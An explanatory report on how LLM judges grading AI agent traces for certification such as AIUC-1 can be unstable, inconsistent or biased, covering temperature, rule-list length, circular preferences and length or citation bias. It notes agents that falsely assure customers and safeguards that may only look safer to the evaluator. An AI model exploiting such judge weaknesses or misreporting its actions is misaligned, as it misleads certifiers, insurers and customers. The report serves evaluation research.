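# Bias, inconsistency and unexplained verdicts in the AI evaluators used to certify AI agents

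## Automated evaluators and how their verdicts lead to a certificate

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that chooses its own steps toward a goal someone else has set. A customer-service agent, for example, can look up an order, check the refund policy, issue the refund and write to the customer without an employee approving each step. The companies that build agents and the banks, hospitals and retailers that buy them want evidence of how the agents behave, and much of that evidence now comes from automated evaluators. An evaluator is any automated procedure that returns a verdict on an agent's work, usually pass or fail. Some evaluators are fixed rules. Others are judges, which are language models prompted to grade the work (researchers also call them "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder").

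A developer may use these verdicts to decide whether to release a new version, and an insurer may use them to price a policy. The verdicts can also support a certificate, a third party's statement that a named agent meets a named standard. Certificates for agents are new. AIUC-1, which one of its auditing firms calls the first assurance standard for AI agents, dates from 2025.

### Traces, and why people stopped reading them all

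Evaluators mostly work from a trace, the full record of one agent run, including messages, tool calls and their results. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm behind AIUC-1, described what a good record contains in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Such a record includes inputs and outputs, retrieved content, every tool call with its parameters and result, the permissions the agent used, any human approvals or overrides, and the consequences of the agent's actions. Many traces also contain reasoning the agent wrote as it worked. AIUC advises treating this reasoning as an unverified explanation, because it may not match the steps the model took.

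The final message alone is a poor guide to how an agent behaved. An agent can end a conversation politely after opening a file it should not have opened. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) designed a joint test for failures of this kind, using 12 ordinary tasks in areas such as customer support and office work. AI models played the users, and nobody attacked the agent. The testers asked, among other things, whether the agent shared more data than the task needed and whether it paid attention to who would see the data. Answering these questions requires reviewing the run and exercising some judgment.

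People can do this, but slowly. Britain's AI Security Institute describes human grading of models as expensive and time-consuming, and attributes the move to automated graders to the growing volume of evaluations. RAND, an American research institute, also describes expert graders as costly and slow. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reported 5,835 technical tests for its AIUC-1 certificate. At ten minutes a trace, one person would need about 970 hours to read them, or nearly six months of full-time work, and AIUC-1 requires new tests every three months.

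The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) names scale and consistency as two attractions of automated grading. Scale is hard to dispute, but consistency should be measured for each judge by checking whether it gives the same verdict when it grades the same trace again.

### Kinds of evaluator

Evaluators differ in what they receive, and this limits what they can find out.

| Evaluator | Receives | Returns |
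|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | The end state of the run (a database, a file, a test result) and the known correct end state | Pass or fail, by rule |
| Judge reading a trace | A rubric (the written criteria) and the trace, or part of it | A verdict, usually with written reasons |
| Judge comparing two outputs | Two outputs for the same task, with instructions for comparing them | The better of the two, or a tie |
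| Tool-using judge | A rubric, the trace, and access to the files, code or databases the agent worked on | A verdict, usually with written reasons, after checks of its own |

Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100, and a customer asks the agent for $240. If the agent handles this correctly, the payment database will show no refund and the manager's queue will contain a request. A fixed check can confirm both quickly and will give the same answer every time. But it will also pass an agent that leaves both records correct and wrongly tells the customer that the money is on its way.

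A judge that reads the trace can catch the false assurance, provided the rubric covers honesty toward customers. But it can check the agent's claims only against the trace. If the agent writes that it has filed the request, and no tool result in the trace confirms or refutes this, the judge has to accept the claim unverified or mark it down on suspicion. A tool-using judge (also called "agent-as-a-judge" in the literature) can query the queue to check. It is also more complicated, so more can go wrong. These four kinds of evaluator can return different verdicts on the same run.

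LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group) describes the usual form of comparison, in which the judge receives two responses and states which is better or calls a tie. This helps developers choose between two versions of a product. It is less directly useful for a certificate, because the better of two runs may still break the refund policy.

### One judge call, step by step

AI judges are fairly simple to set up. *Your mental model for AI testing*, a Chrome for Developers guide for people who build web applications, gives a small example in which a judge decides whether an AI-written motto suits a brand. A short function sends the judge a prompt, then extracts from the reply the word PASS or FAIL and a rationale, the judge's written reasons for its verdict. A call that grades an agent has the same parts, but the judge has much more to read.

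The process begins with the rubric, which a person usually writes. For the refund case, it might have two lines: fail the run if the agent pays out more than $100 without a recorded approval, and fail the run if the agent tells the customer something the tool results do not support. Everything the judge is supposed to check has to be in the rubric or the surrounding instructions. Without the second line, a judge following the rubric would not fail the run for the false assurance.

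A program then assembles the prompt from the instructions, the rubric, the trace and a description of the expected answer format. If the trace is too long for the model, or costs more to process than the tester wants to pay, somebody has to decide what to cut or summarize, and any tool call left out of the prompt cannot affect the verdict.

Next the model generates its reply one small piece of text at a time, usually drawing each piece from a range of probable continuations, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If the instructions put the rationale first, the model generates the verdict from text that already contains an argument. If they put the verdict first, the model writes the argument after the decision. In both cases the rationale is more generated text, not a log of the computation that produced the verdict.

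Finally, ordinary code extracts the one-word verdict and stores it. The rationale may go into an archive, but only the verdict counts toward the pass rate.

A good deal of research goes into the choices made at each of these steps. RAND compared five methods of grading single texts against a rubric, using four benchmarks that experts had already graded. One method uses a single rubric, another breaks the rubric down into separate criteria, and a third has software search for a better prompt. RAND made the comparison because existing judges suffer from bias, low robustness and poor alignment with experts, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields, where a buyer would most want a certificate to be reliable.

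### From a verdict to a certificate

A hypothetical refund example in AIUC's submission can illustrate how a verdict leads to a certificate. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorized refund or calls the wrong payment tool. A tester writes a scenario meant to provoke this, such as a customer who grows angry and insists that a manager has already agreed. The agent handles the conversation and leaves a trace, and an evaluator (or a person) gives a verdict on the trace. The tester then compares the pass rate across many scenarios with an acceptance criterion, and the result becomes evidence for a requirement in the standard. In this case the requirement is D004, under which outside experts must test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. Once the certifier has evidence for all the applicable requirements, it can issue the certificate.

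Errors in individual verdicts carry through to the certificate. Suppose an agent must pass at least 95% of 200 refund scenarios. It actually fails 14, so its true pass rate of 93% is too low. If the evaluator makes five false passes, passing runs that should fail, the recorded failures drop to nine and the pass rate rises to 95.5%, which meets the criterion. The opposite error, a false fail, can cause an agent that deserved to pass to be rejected, and the reader of the certificate can't see either kind of error.

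The 95% in that example is invented because AIUC's controls for D004 set no minimum pass rate. They cover the choice of qualified assessors, quarterly testing, and the documentation of scope, results and repairs. In AIUC's refund example, the acceptance criterion appears in the test report, and the institution that wants to use the agent decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Underwriting Superintelligence* that much of the standard is about disclosure because a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks. Two certified agents may therefore have quite different test results.

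AIUC's co-founders explained in the interview that insurance underwriters can feed the same numbers, the frequency and severity of test failures, directly into a pricing model. An evaluator that misses failures would therefore lead insurers to charge too little.

### AIUC-1 in practice

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with a plan to combine standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. By ElevenLabs' count, the standard now has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Many concern paperwork and engineering, such as keeping logs, limiting an agent's access to data, or having a plan for a security breach. Six require testing by outsiders, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks the customer has defined, invented facts and tool calls.

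AIUC runs the technical tests, an accredited outside audit firm assesses the controls, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorized auditor. BSI, the British standards body, also audits operational controls. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, won full accreditation in November after AIUC watched it audit the customer-service company Cresta. Sensiba says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that AIUC's part includes thousands of adversarial prompts.

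AIUC starts with a gap analysis, comparing the product with the standard line by line. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group for cloud security, AIUC's team then helps the developer close the gaps and runs the technical tests before the full audit. The tests take several rounds. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that a first round can find failure rates of up to 25% on certain kinds of attack, and that these rates often drop by 90% once the developer has added safeguards. A drop from 25% to 2.5% would be a large improvement if the grading is sound, but a safeguard that only made answers look safer to the evaluator would also lower the measured rate.

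A certificate lasts one year, and the developer commits to technical tests every quarter. The developer also pays a five- to six-figure sum in dollars, which creates a conflict of interest.

The list of certificate holders has grown quickly. UiPath, which sells automation software, says outside evaluators tested its products on more than 2,000 risk scenarios. Fieldguide obtained a certificate in May for agents that do audit work (Fieldguide, 2026). KPMG, the first of the Big Four accounting firms to have its own agentic system certified, names Fin (customer service), Harvey (legal work), and Cursor and Lovable (both software development) among the other holders. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, a financial software company, joined them on November 18.

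In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body of American certified public accountants, partnered with AIUC to provide a review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of this kind. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's framework under which accountants examine how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. SOC 2 provides evidence about the company but does not score an agent's runs, so evidence about the agent's behavior still has to come from AIUC-1.

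AIUC-1 remains a private standard, and AIUC itself accredits the auditors. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative. AIUC cites the initiative in its submission and describes its own definition of an agent as broadly consistent with NIST's.

### Who or what grades the AIUC-1 tests

AIUC's submission details who tests, how often, and what the tester should record, but its controls for outside testing do not specify how a tester decides that an agent passed a scenario. For harmful outputs, the controls suggest basing the method on industry benchmarks such as ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, but do not specify who or what should grade the outputs. When Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani described the audit to The Cognitive Revolution, they gave failure rates but did not explain what counted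 as a failure.

It is unclear whether AIUC uses AI judges. With thousands of tests per product, some automation seems likely, but fixed checks could settle many of the tool-call scenarios, and people could grade the doubtful cases. The known weaknesses of AI judges affect an AIUC-1 certificate only to the extent that such judges were used, and a buyer would have to ask how much they were.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* shows that this kind of disclosure is possible. It states that the benchmark's safety grades come from a tuned ensemble of evaluation models, which assesses responses to 12,000 private test prompts in each language. However, AILuminate covers chat systems, whose responses are much shorter than agents' traces.

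Judges are easier to find in the tests that developers run for themselves. A company uses a release test to decide whether to ship. It chooses the tasks, the evaluator and the threshold, and it can keep the result private, whereas a certificate has to convince people outside the company. The guide from Chrome for Developers recommends judges to ordinary web developers for this internal work, and LSEG describes the method for finance. The report by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (2025) on a pilot of AI assurance testing includes a chapter on using judges "with skill and caution".

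Under requirement C002 of AIUC-1, a developer must test its agent internally before deployment and keep the results and the sign-off as evidence. In E004, AIUC gives a 10% shift in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs formal approval. If the developer used a judge for its internal tests, the judge's verdicts are among the records behind the certificate, whatever method AIUC uses for its own tests.

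### What makes a verdict good

Researchers test an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts from human experts or a deterministic check that the researchers treat as correct. Self-agreement is how often an evaluator repeats its verdict on identical input. Bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by a feature that should not affect them, such as the length of an answer. Validity is how well a verdict measures the property it is supposed to measure. A rationale is faithful if it states what determined the verdict, and it can sound convincing without being faithful.

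A judge can easily have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a judge might compare two answers and always pick the one it receives first. If it is given the same pair a thousand times in the same order, it will return the same verdict every time, so its self-agreement is perfect. But if the two answers are swapped, it will pick the other one. Its verdict depends only on their order, so it is wholly biased. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. It may still write a fluent paragraph after each verdict about the winner's accuracy and clear structure.

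## Why the same agent can receive conflicting verdicts

Two testers can grade the same refund conversation with the same judge and get different verdicts, one a pass and the other a fail. The judge may be unstable, meaning it returns different verdicts on the same trace. It may also be incoherent, meaning its verdicts on related questions contradict one another. For example, it might always pass the run when given the whole rubric but always fail it when given only the line about honesty toward customers. Such a judge could have perfect self-agreement, and the testers would still get different verdicts if they had divided up the rubric differently.

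Asking again is a partial cure for instability. It does nothing for incoherence.

### Random sampling

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a judge picks each piece of its reply from the probable continuations. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each continuation to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the judge is about to write its verdict, and PASS has a probability of 70% and FAIL 30%. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of PASS rises to 84%, at 0.2 it rises to 99%, and at 0 the software always picks the more likely word, PASS.

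If the judge writes its reasons first, chance affects its output well before the verdict. One call may begin by discussing a missing approval, and the next by discussing the agent's patience with an angry customer.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026), Yagubyan measured the effect by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly compare 29 pairs of answers. The pairs covered ten kinds of task, including coding, writing and ethics. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, and also scored each answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of the 50 comparisons that differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair (first answer, second answer or tie).

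The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but few questions were close to the average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and on roughly three questions in ten a judge never flipped. On eight of the 29 questions, each judge's flip rate was above 20%. The highest was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question, so even its most common verdict came up less than half the time. The chance that two calls disagree is higher than the flip rate. If a judge splits 86 to 14 on a question, two calls will disagree 24% of the time.

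These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary grading. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were strong (they averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10), which makes picking a winner hard. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between calls, so the order, not chance, may have caused some flips. Both judges were small models from a single provider, and Yagubyan says the main next step is to repeat the study with other providers' models.

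### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes much, but not all, of the randomness. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times per question at that setting, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

A Microsoft test more closely resembled agent certification. *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on the company's Foundry blog, describes 600 synthetic conversations in which agents used mapping tools to answer questions about weather, distances and places. Under one judge prompt, Intent Resolution, models scored from 1 to 5 whether the agent had understood and fulfilled the user's request. Five OpenAI models each graded the same input 100 times at temperature zero. The last column below shows how often each model would have passed the agent if the pass mark were 4.

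| Judge | Scores of 3 | Scores of 4 | Scores of 5 | Passes if 4 is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 34 | 62 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 48 | 52 | 0 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100% |

With a pass mark of 3, all 500 gradings would have been passes, and the variation in scores would not have shown in the verdicts. A pass mark of 4 would have split GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts almost evenly between pass and fail. How much an unsteady score matters depends on where the tester sets the pass mark and how many runs score close to it.

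The likely cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A company that serves a model to many customers processes their requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. This almost never affects the output, but if two candidate words are nearly tied, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may change too.

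kaiqi suggests near-ties of this kind as the explanation but did not test it. Yagubyan also points to the provider's systems, though there the shuffled answers offer a rival explanation. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 50% even at temperature zero, which is about what a judge that always chose the first answer would produce. The problem does not seem to be confined to OpenAI. Koios' *The Reliability Mirage in AI Judges*, a short summary of a paper by Fiona Lau, says that Gemini and Claude judges also gave varying scores to identical inputs at temperature zero.

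Even when temperature zero makes verdicts consistent, it also hides how uncertain they are. A judge that gives PASS a 51% probability will return PASS nearly every time, just like one that gives it 99%. If that verdict is wrong, repeating the evaluation will nearly always repeat the error.

### Prompt wording, updates and the choice of judge

The causes described so far operate even when the tester changes nothing. Testers also change things, sometimes without knowing it.

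The wording of the judge's prompt is the most obvious example. Yagubyan rewrote a prompt in a different style without changing its meaning, then called each judge 20 times per question with each version, using ten questions. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 judge-question pairs. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because when a judge is evenly split on a question, two batches of 20 calls can produce different majorities even with the same prompt. But rewriting a prompt can have large effects. When Microsoft revised its Intent Resolution prompt, average agreement between judge models on pass or fail rose from 75.6% to 88.9%, and variation between repeated calls fell by about a third.

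The material in a judge's prompt affects its verdict as much as the instructions do. kaiqi gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris and then asks whether it will be sunny "there" tomorrow. A judge that receives only the second exchange may mark a correct answer about Paris as irrelevant.

A provider can also update the model behind a product name, so that a different model grades the traces even though the tester's prompt, rubric and traces stay the same. Providers often sell dated versions that stay fixed, and a careful tester will name one. The Microsoft post gives a dated version for the model that powered its agents, but lists its judges only by general names such as GPT-4o.

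Neither Yagubyan nor kaiqi measured the effect of a silent update, but Yagubyan's two judges give a rough idea of the possible effect because they are small models from successive generations by the same company. Their majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions (76%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.51, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A provider that replaced one judge with the other might therefore reverse about a quarter of the verdicts on hard cases like these.

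This is a particular problem for a standard with quarterly tests, such as AIUC-1. If an agent's pass rate falls from 96% to 93% between March and June, the agent may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. The tester can tell these apart by keeping some of March's traces and having the June judge regrade them.

Openly choosing a different judge has a similar effect. On the Microsoft conversations, average agreement between pairs of judge models was around 80%, and kaiqi found that some models were consistently more lenient than others. The human experts in that study also disagreed at times, agreeing with one another on 89–93% of pass-or-fail decisions and only 60–70% of scores from 1 to 5.

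Choosing the most accurate judge does not guarantee consistent verdicts. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026) tested judges on instructions with several constraints, and measured variation from random sampling separately from variation caused by changes to the prompt or the response. The judges with the most correct verdicts were not always the most consistent. Letting judges reason before answering made them more accurate but did not reliably make them more consistent.

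### What a majority vote can fix

The standard remedy for random variation is to call the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge passes a borderline run 70% of the time. With three calls, the majority verdict is a pass 78% of the time. All three calls pass the run 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two do 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With 11 calls, the majority verdict is a pass 92% of the time.

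| Chance of a pass in one call | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote makes the judge's most frequent verdict even more likely, which helps only if that verdict is correct. If a run deserves to fail and a single call catches the failure 30% of the time, a majority of 11 calls will catch it only 8% of the time. The records will still look better, because the verdict will rarely change when the vote is repeated.

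The same thing happens to a pass rate. Suppose that, for the agent that must pass 95% of 200 refund scenarios, the judge always passes 176 of the traces, always fails four, and passes each of the other 20 with a probability of 70%. On average the agent will pass 190 traces, exactly the 95% required. But if the tester grades the same 200 traces many times, the agent will meet the criterion in only about 61% of the gradings. If the tester instead takes the majority verdict of 11 calls on each trace, the agent will qualify more than 99.9% of the time. If all 20 borderline traces should have failed, the true pass rate is 88%, and voting means that an agent that should fail will almost always qualify.

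Yagubyan estimated how many calls a stable majority needs, using each judge's majority verdict over 50 calls as the target. Averaged over easy and hard questions, a single call matched the target 86.6% of the time, while three calls were enough for about 90% and 11 for 95%. On the 14 easy questions, three calls gave 95%. On the 15 hard ones, it took 15 calls to reach 90%, and even 50 were too few for 95%. The table above helps explain why hard questions need more calls. When a judge is split 55 to 45, the majority of 11 calls matches its more frequent verdict only 63% of the time, and reaching 95% would take roughly 270 calls. All these percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan had no human reference labels, so the study cannot show how often that verdict was right.

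The more useful result of repeated calls may be how the verdicts split. If a judge passes the same run only six times out of 11, its verdict is unreliable, and the tester could send the run to a person. Yagubyan recommends marking questions with a flip rate above 20% as uncertain. For decisions such as a model release, the study recommends 50 calls and judges from at least two providers. Using a second provider helps offset the biases of a single model, which repetition cannot do. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, similarly found that averaging over several models worked better than running one model several times.

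### Many rules in one prompt

A judge can also contradict itself for reasons other than sampling noise. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a judge may find a rule broken when it checks that rule alone, but unbroken when it checks the same rule as part of a longer list.

The researchers, mostly at Princeton, gave six judges 500 scenarios, each with a user's request and an AI's response. The judges checked the responses against 57 short rules simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. In one arrangement, the judge received the full list and decided whether the response broke each rule, then whether it broke the list as a whole. In the other, it received one rule per call. Judges could answer yes, no or unsure, and the researchers repeated every call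 five times.

A response that breaks any one rule also breaks the list. The judge's verdict on the list should therefore match its most severe verdict on any single rule ("yes" is the most severe, then "unsure", then "no"). The inconsistency rate is the share of scenarios in which the two verdicts differ. With lists of two rules, it was roughly 10–30%, depending on the judge. It rose with the number of rules, reaching 40–80% with all 57.

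In one scenario, a tired parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and doesn't want a lecture about consulting doctors. The AI gives doses and says that in the parent's place it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model Anthropic released in October 2026, judged that this response broke the rule against giving regulated advice when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violations when the prompt contained the full list of rules.

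When a judge went through all 57 rules in one reply, its overall verdict almost always matched the individual verdicts in that reply, so the judges were not simply losing track of their own findings. The individual verdicts themselves had changed. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, and nearly all of the shifts were toward leniency.

The judges' written reasoning suggests that they scrutinize each rule less when the list is long, though that reasoning may not reflect what caused a verdict. In one scenario, a passenger who has been drinking asks whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the AI says yes. The judge GPT-OSS-120B wrote several paragraphs when it checked only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, and concluded that the AI was encouraging drunk driving. When it checked the full list, it gave that rule two short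 sentences and found no violation.

The rule-by-rule verdicts are not necessarily correct. The study has no reference labels, and checking rules separately creates many chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of checks, and these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm 68% of the time. Such false alarms may explain part of the rise in inconsistency with longer lists. Some of the largest shifts also involved style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", where a lenient reading does little harm.

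But the shifts also affected rules that matter a great deal for agents. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing unassigned objectives when that rule appeared in the full list. Liao and colleagues also report that the judges were more lenient on the rule about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. In a separate test, the researchers told the judges how much authority each rule had and did not count missed violations of rules below the top level. Every judge was still inconsistent in at least 20% of scenarios.

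Liao and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Prompting.** They required the judge to fill in a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one. Compared with simpler prompts, this reduced inconsistency for three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Stating the rules' order of authority also helped three judges and made two worse.
- **Retraining.** They trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, by rewarding it when its verdict on the full list matched what its separate verdicts implied. On new scenarios its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Its reasoning about the full list also became longer, from an average of about 1,600 tokens (short pieces of text) to 2,200.
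- **Clearer rules.** They had one AI process revise the rules while another searched for scenarios that remained ambiguous. The two best revisions made the judge consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on only about 4% where it had been consistent.

The revised lists specified which rules take priority and when certain rules do not apply. This is probably the most attractive remedy for a certifier because it doesn't depend on which judge the tester uses. It also changes the standard, since an exemption can remove a contradiction by permitting something the original rule prohibited. Liao and colleagues say that people should check any such revision.

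The number of rules a judge checks per call can therefore affect the verdict when a standard has dozens of requirements. AIUC-1 has 51, close to the 57 in the study, but a judge wouldn't need to check them all against a trace, since many concern documents and engineering. Even so, the rubric for a single requirement, such as one on harmful outputs, might have 40 lines covering different kinds of harm. Grading 200 traces against it would take 200 calls with the whole rubric in each prompt, or 8,000 calls with one line per prompt. Using the whole rubric is cheaper, but it also makes the agent more likely to pass.

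A tester could grade a sample of traces twice, once with all the criteria together and once with each criterion separately, and have a person review the cases where the verdicts differ. The tester should at least report how many criteria the judge received at once. Without that detail, another tester could use the same rubric and judge and reach the opposite verdict.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

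A judge can grade a run on its own or compare it with another run, and the results may conflict. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had judges score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. It counted a conflict if the judge preferred the lower-scored answer, called a tie between answers with different scores, or picked a winner between answers with the same score. GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted on 28% of pairs. For the three Llama models in the main test, the rate ranged from 23% for the largest to 37% for the smallest.

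Much of this comes from limiting judges to five whole-number scores. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both answers receive a 4, the most likely score, even though the judge favors the first, with an average of 4.4 against 3.6. Wang and colleagues therefore asked for scores on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. With the largest Llama model as judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

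A judge's scores and its direct comparisons conflict more often when the answers are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easier set and from a single model in the harder set. For the most consistent judge, GPT-5-Chat, the answer with the higher score also won the direct comparison in 78% of pairs in the easier set and 42% in the harder one. For the least consistent judge, the two methods agreed in 46% and 20% of pairs.

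Feng and colleagues suggest that a model is poorly calibrated on what a score means when it rates one answer alone, and that a second answer gives it a point of comparison. But comparisons can also mislead, by producing a winner when the answers are nearly equal. In Yagubyan's study, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, and on many questions they picked the same one nearly every time.

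A developer could run into this conflict when moving from a release decision to a certificate. Direct comparisons may favor the new version of an agent, while the old version passes more scenarios when the judge grades each run against the rubric. The rubric result is the relevant one for the certificate.

### Circular preferences

A judge that only makes comparisons can still contradict itself. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no best answer. A milder contradiction is to rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues looked for both kinds in sets of five answers. GPT-4o produced at least one contradiction in 24% of the sets, the largest Llama model in 15%, and the smallest Llama model in 55%.

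Most of these contradictions involved ties. Even a judge that measures quality exactly can contradict itself this way if it calls a tie whenever two answers are within 0.4 points of each other. Given answers worth 8.0, 7.7 and 7.4, it will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefer the first to the third. The study's procedure also created ties. The judge compared each pair in both orders, a common precaution against favoring whichever answer comes first, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. When they instead added the judge's probabilities across both orders and took the most likely outcome, the contradiction rate for GPT-4o fell from 24% to 6%.

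Circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, need a different explanation. Feng and colleagues propose that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, perhaps rewarding accuracy in one comparison and clarity in another. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair. Contradictions when the order of a pair was swapped fell by 16%, and violations of a consistent overall ranking fell by 11%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained with a fixed rubric.

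Fixed criteria cannot rule out circles in any case. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer wins on more of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The judge has applied the same rule each time, but its preferences are circular. A rubric can prevent this by giving each criterion a weight and adding up the points, or by stating which criterion takes priority.

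Full circles seem to be fairly rare, and Feng and colleagues' figures also suggest this. They counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of a judge's comparisons to form a consistent ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge on the harder set, this was about 4.1 of the 30 verdicts on each question (15 pairs, each in both orders). But the judge gave contradictory verdicts in the two orders on 25% of the pairs, or about 3.75 per question, and each contradiction requires at least one change, so circles can account for little of the total. When 20 graduate students compared a sample of the harder answers, with different students seeing the two orders, their verdicts also conflicted, on 33% of pairs.

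Even if circular preferences are rare, they can affect which version of an agent a company releases. Suppose a judge prefers version A to B, B to C, and C to A. A company that compares A with B first and then tests the winner against C will release C, but if it starts with B and C and then tests the winner against A, it will release A. A company that already sells version A could replace it with C, then B, and then A again, and the judge would rate each change as an improvement.

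## How judge bias arises

A stable, coherent judge can still be biased. Suppose the refund agent handles its cases identically but closes some runs with a short message and others with a long message that adds nothing. If the judge passes the runs with long messages more often, length is influencing a verdict that should depend on approvals and honesty.

To test for bias, a researcher changes one feature that should not matter, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether verdicts shift in one direction. For numerical scores, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that an unbiased judge gives the same average score before and after an edit that preserves an answer's facts and logic.

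Some verdicts would change even without an edit, through random error. To separate these changes from the edit's effect, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also sent judges the unedited prompt twice. If a judge changes 26 of 100 verdicts after an edit, but 10 of 100 when it receives the same prompt again, the excess is 16 in 100. The true effect can be slightly larger, because chance sometimes flips a changed verdict back. They call the effect a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 in 100. They also recorded which answer gained, since an edit could make a judge more erratic without favoring either answer.

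A justified preference is harder to rule out. A longer answer may contain a useful warning, and a judge that rewards it for that reason is right to do so. Xu and colleagues therefore had graduate students compare original and edited answers on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. They used 250 pairs for each of six kinds of edit, and the average ratings fell between 2.94 and 3.04. If people see no difference in quality, a drop in the judge's score is hard to justify. Some doubt remains even then, because a note that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful is some evidence to a reader who can't check the answer.

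Lukassen and colleagues' figures show how much judge bias has changed in two years. They tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and told all of them to ignore the answers' order and length. The table gives the excess, in verdicts per 100.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
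| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |

### Answer position

Position bias is the best-known bias of judges that compare answers, and the easiest to test. A researcher swaps the order of the two answers and checks whether the judge still picks the same one. Measured this way, the bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges in the table.

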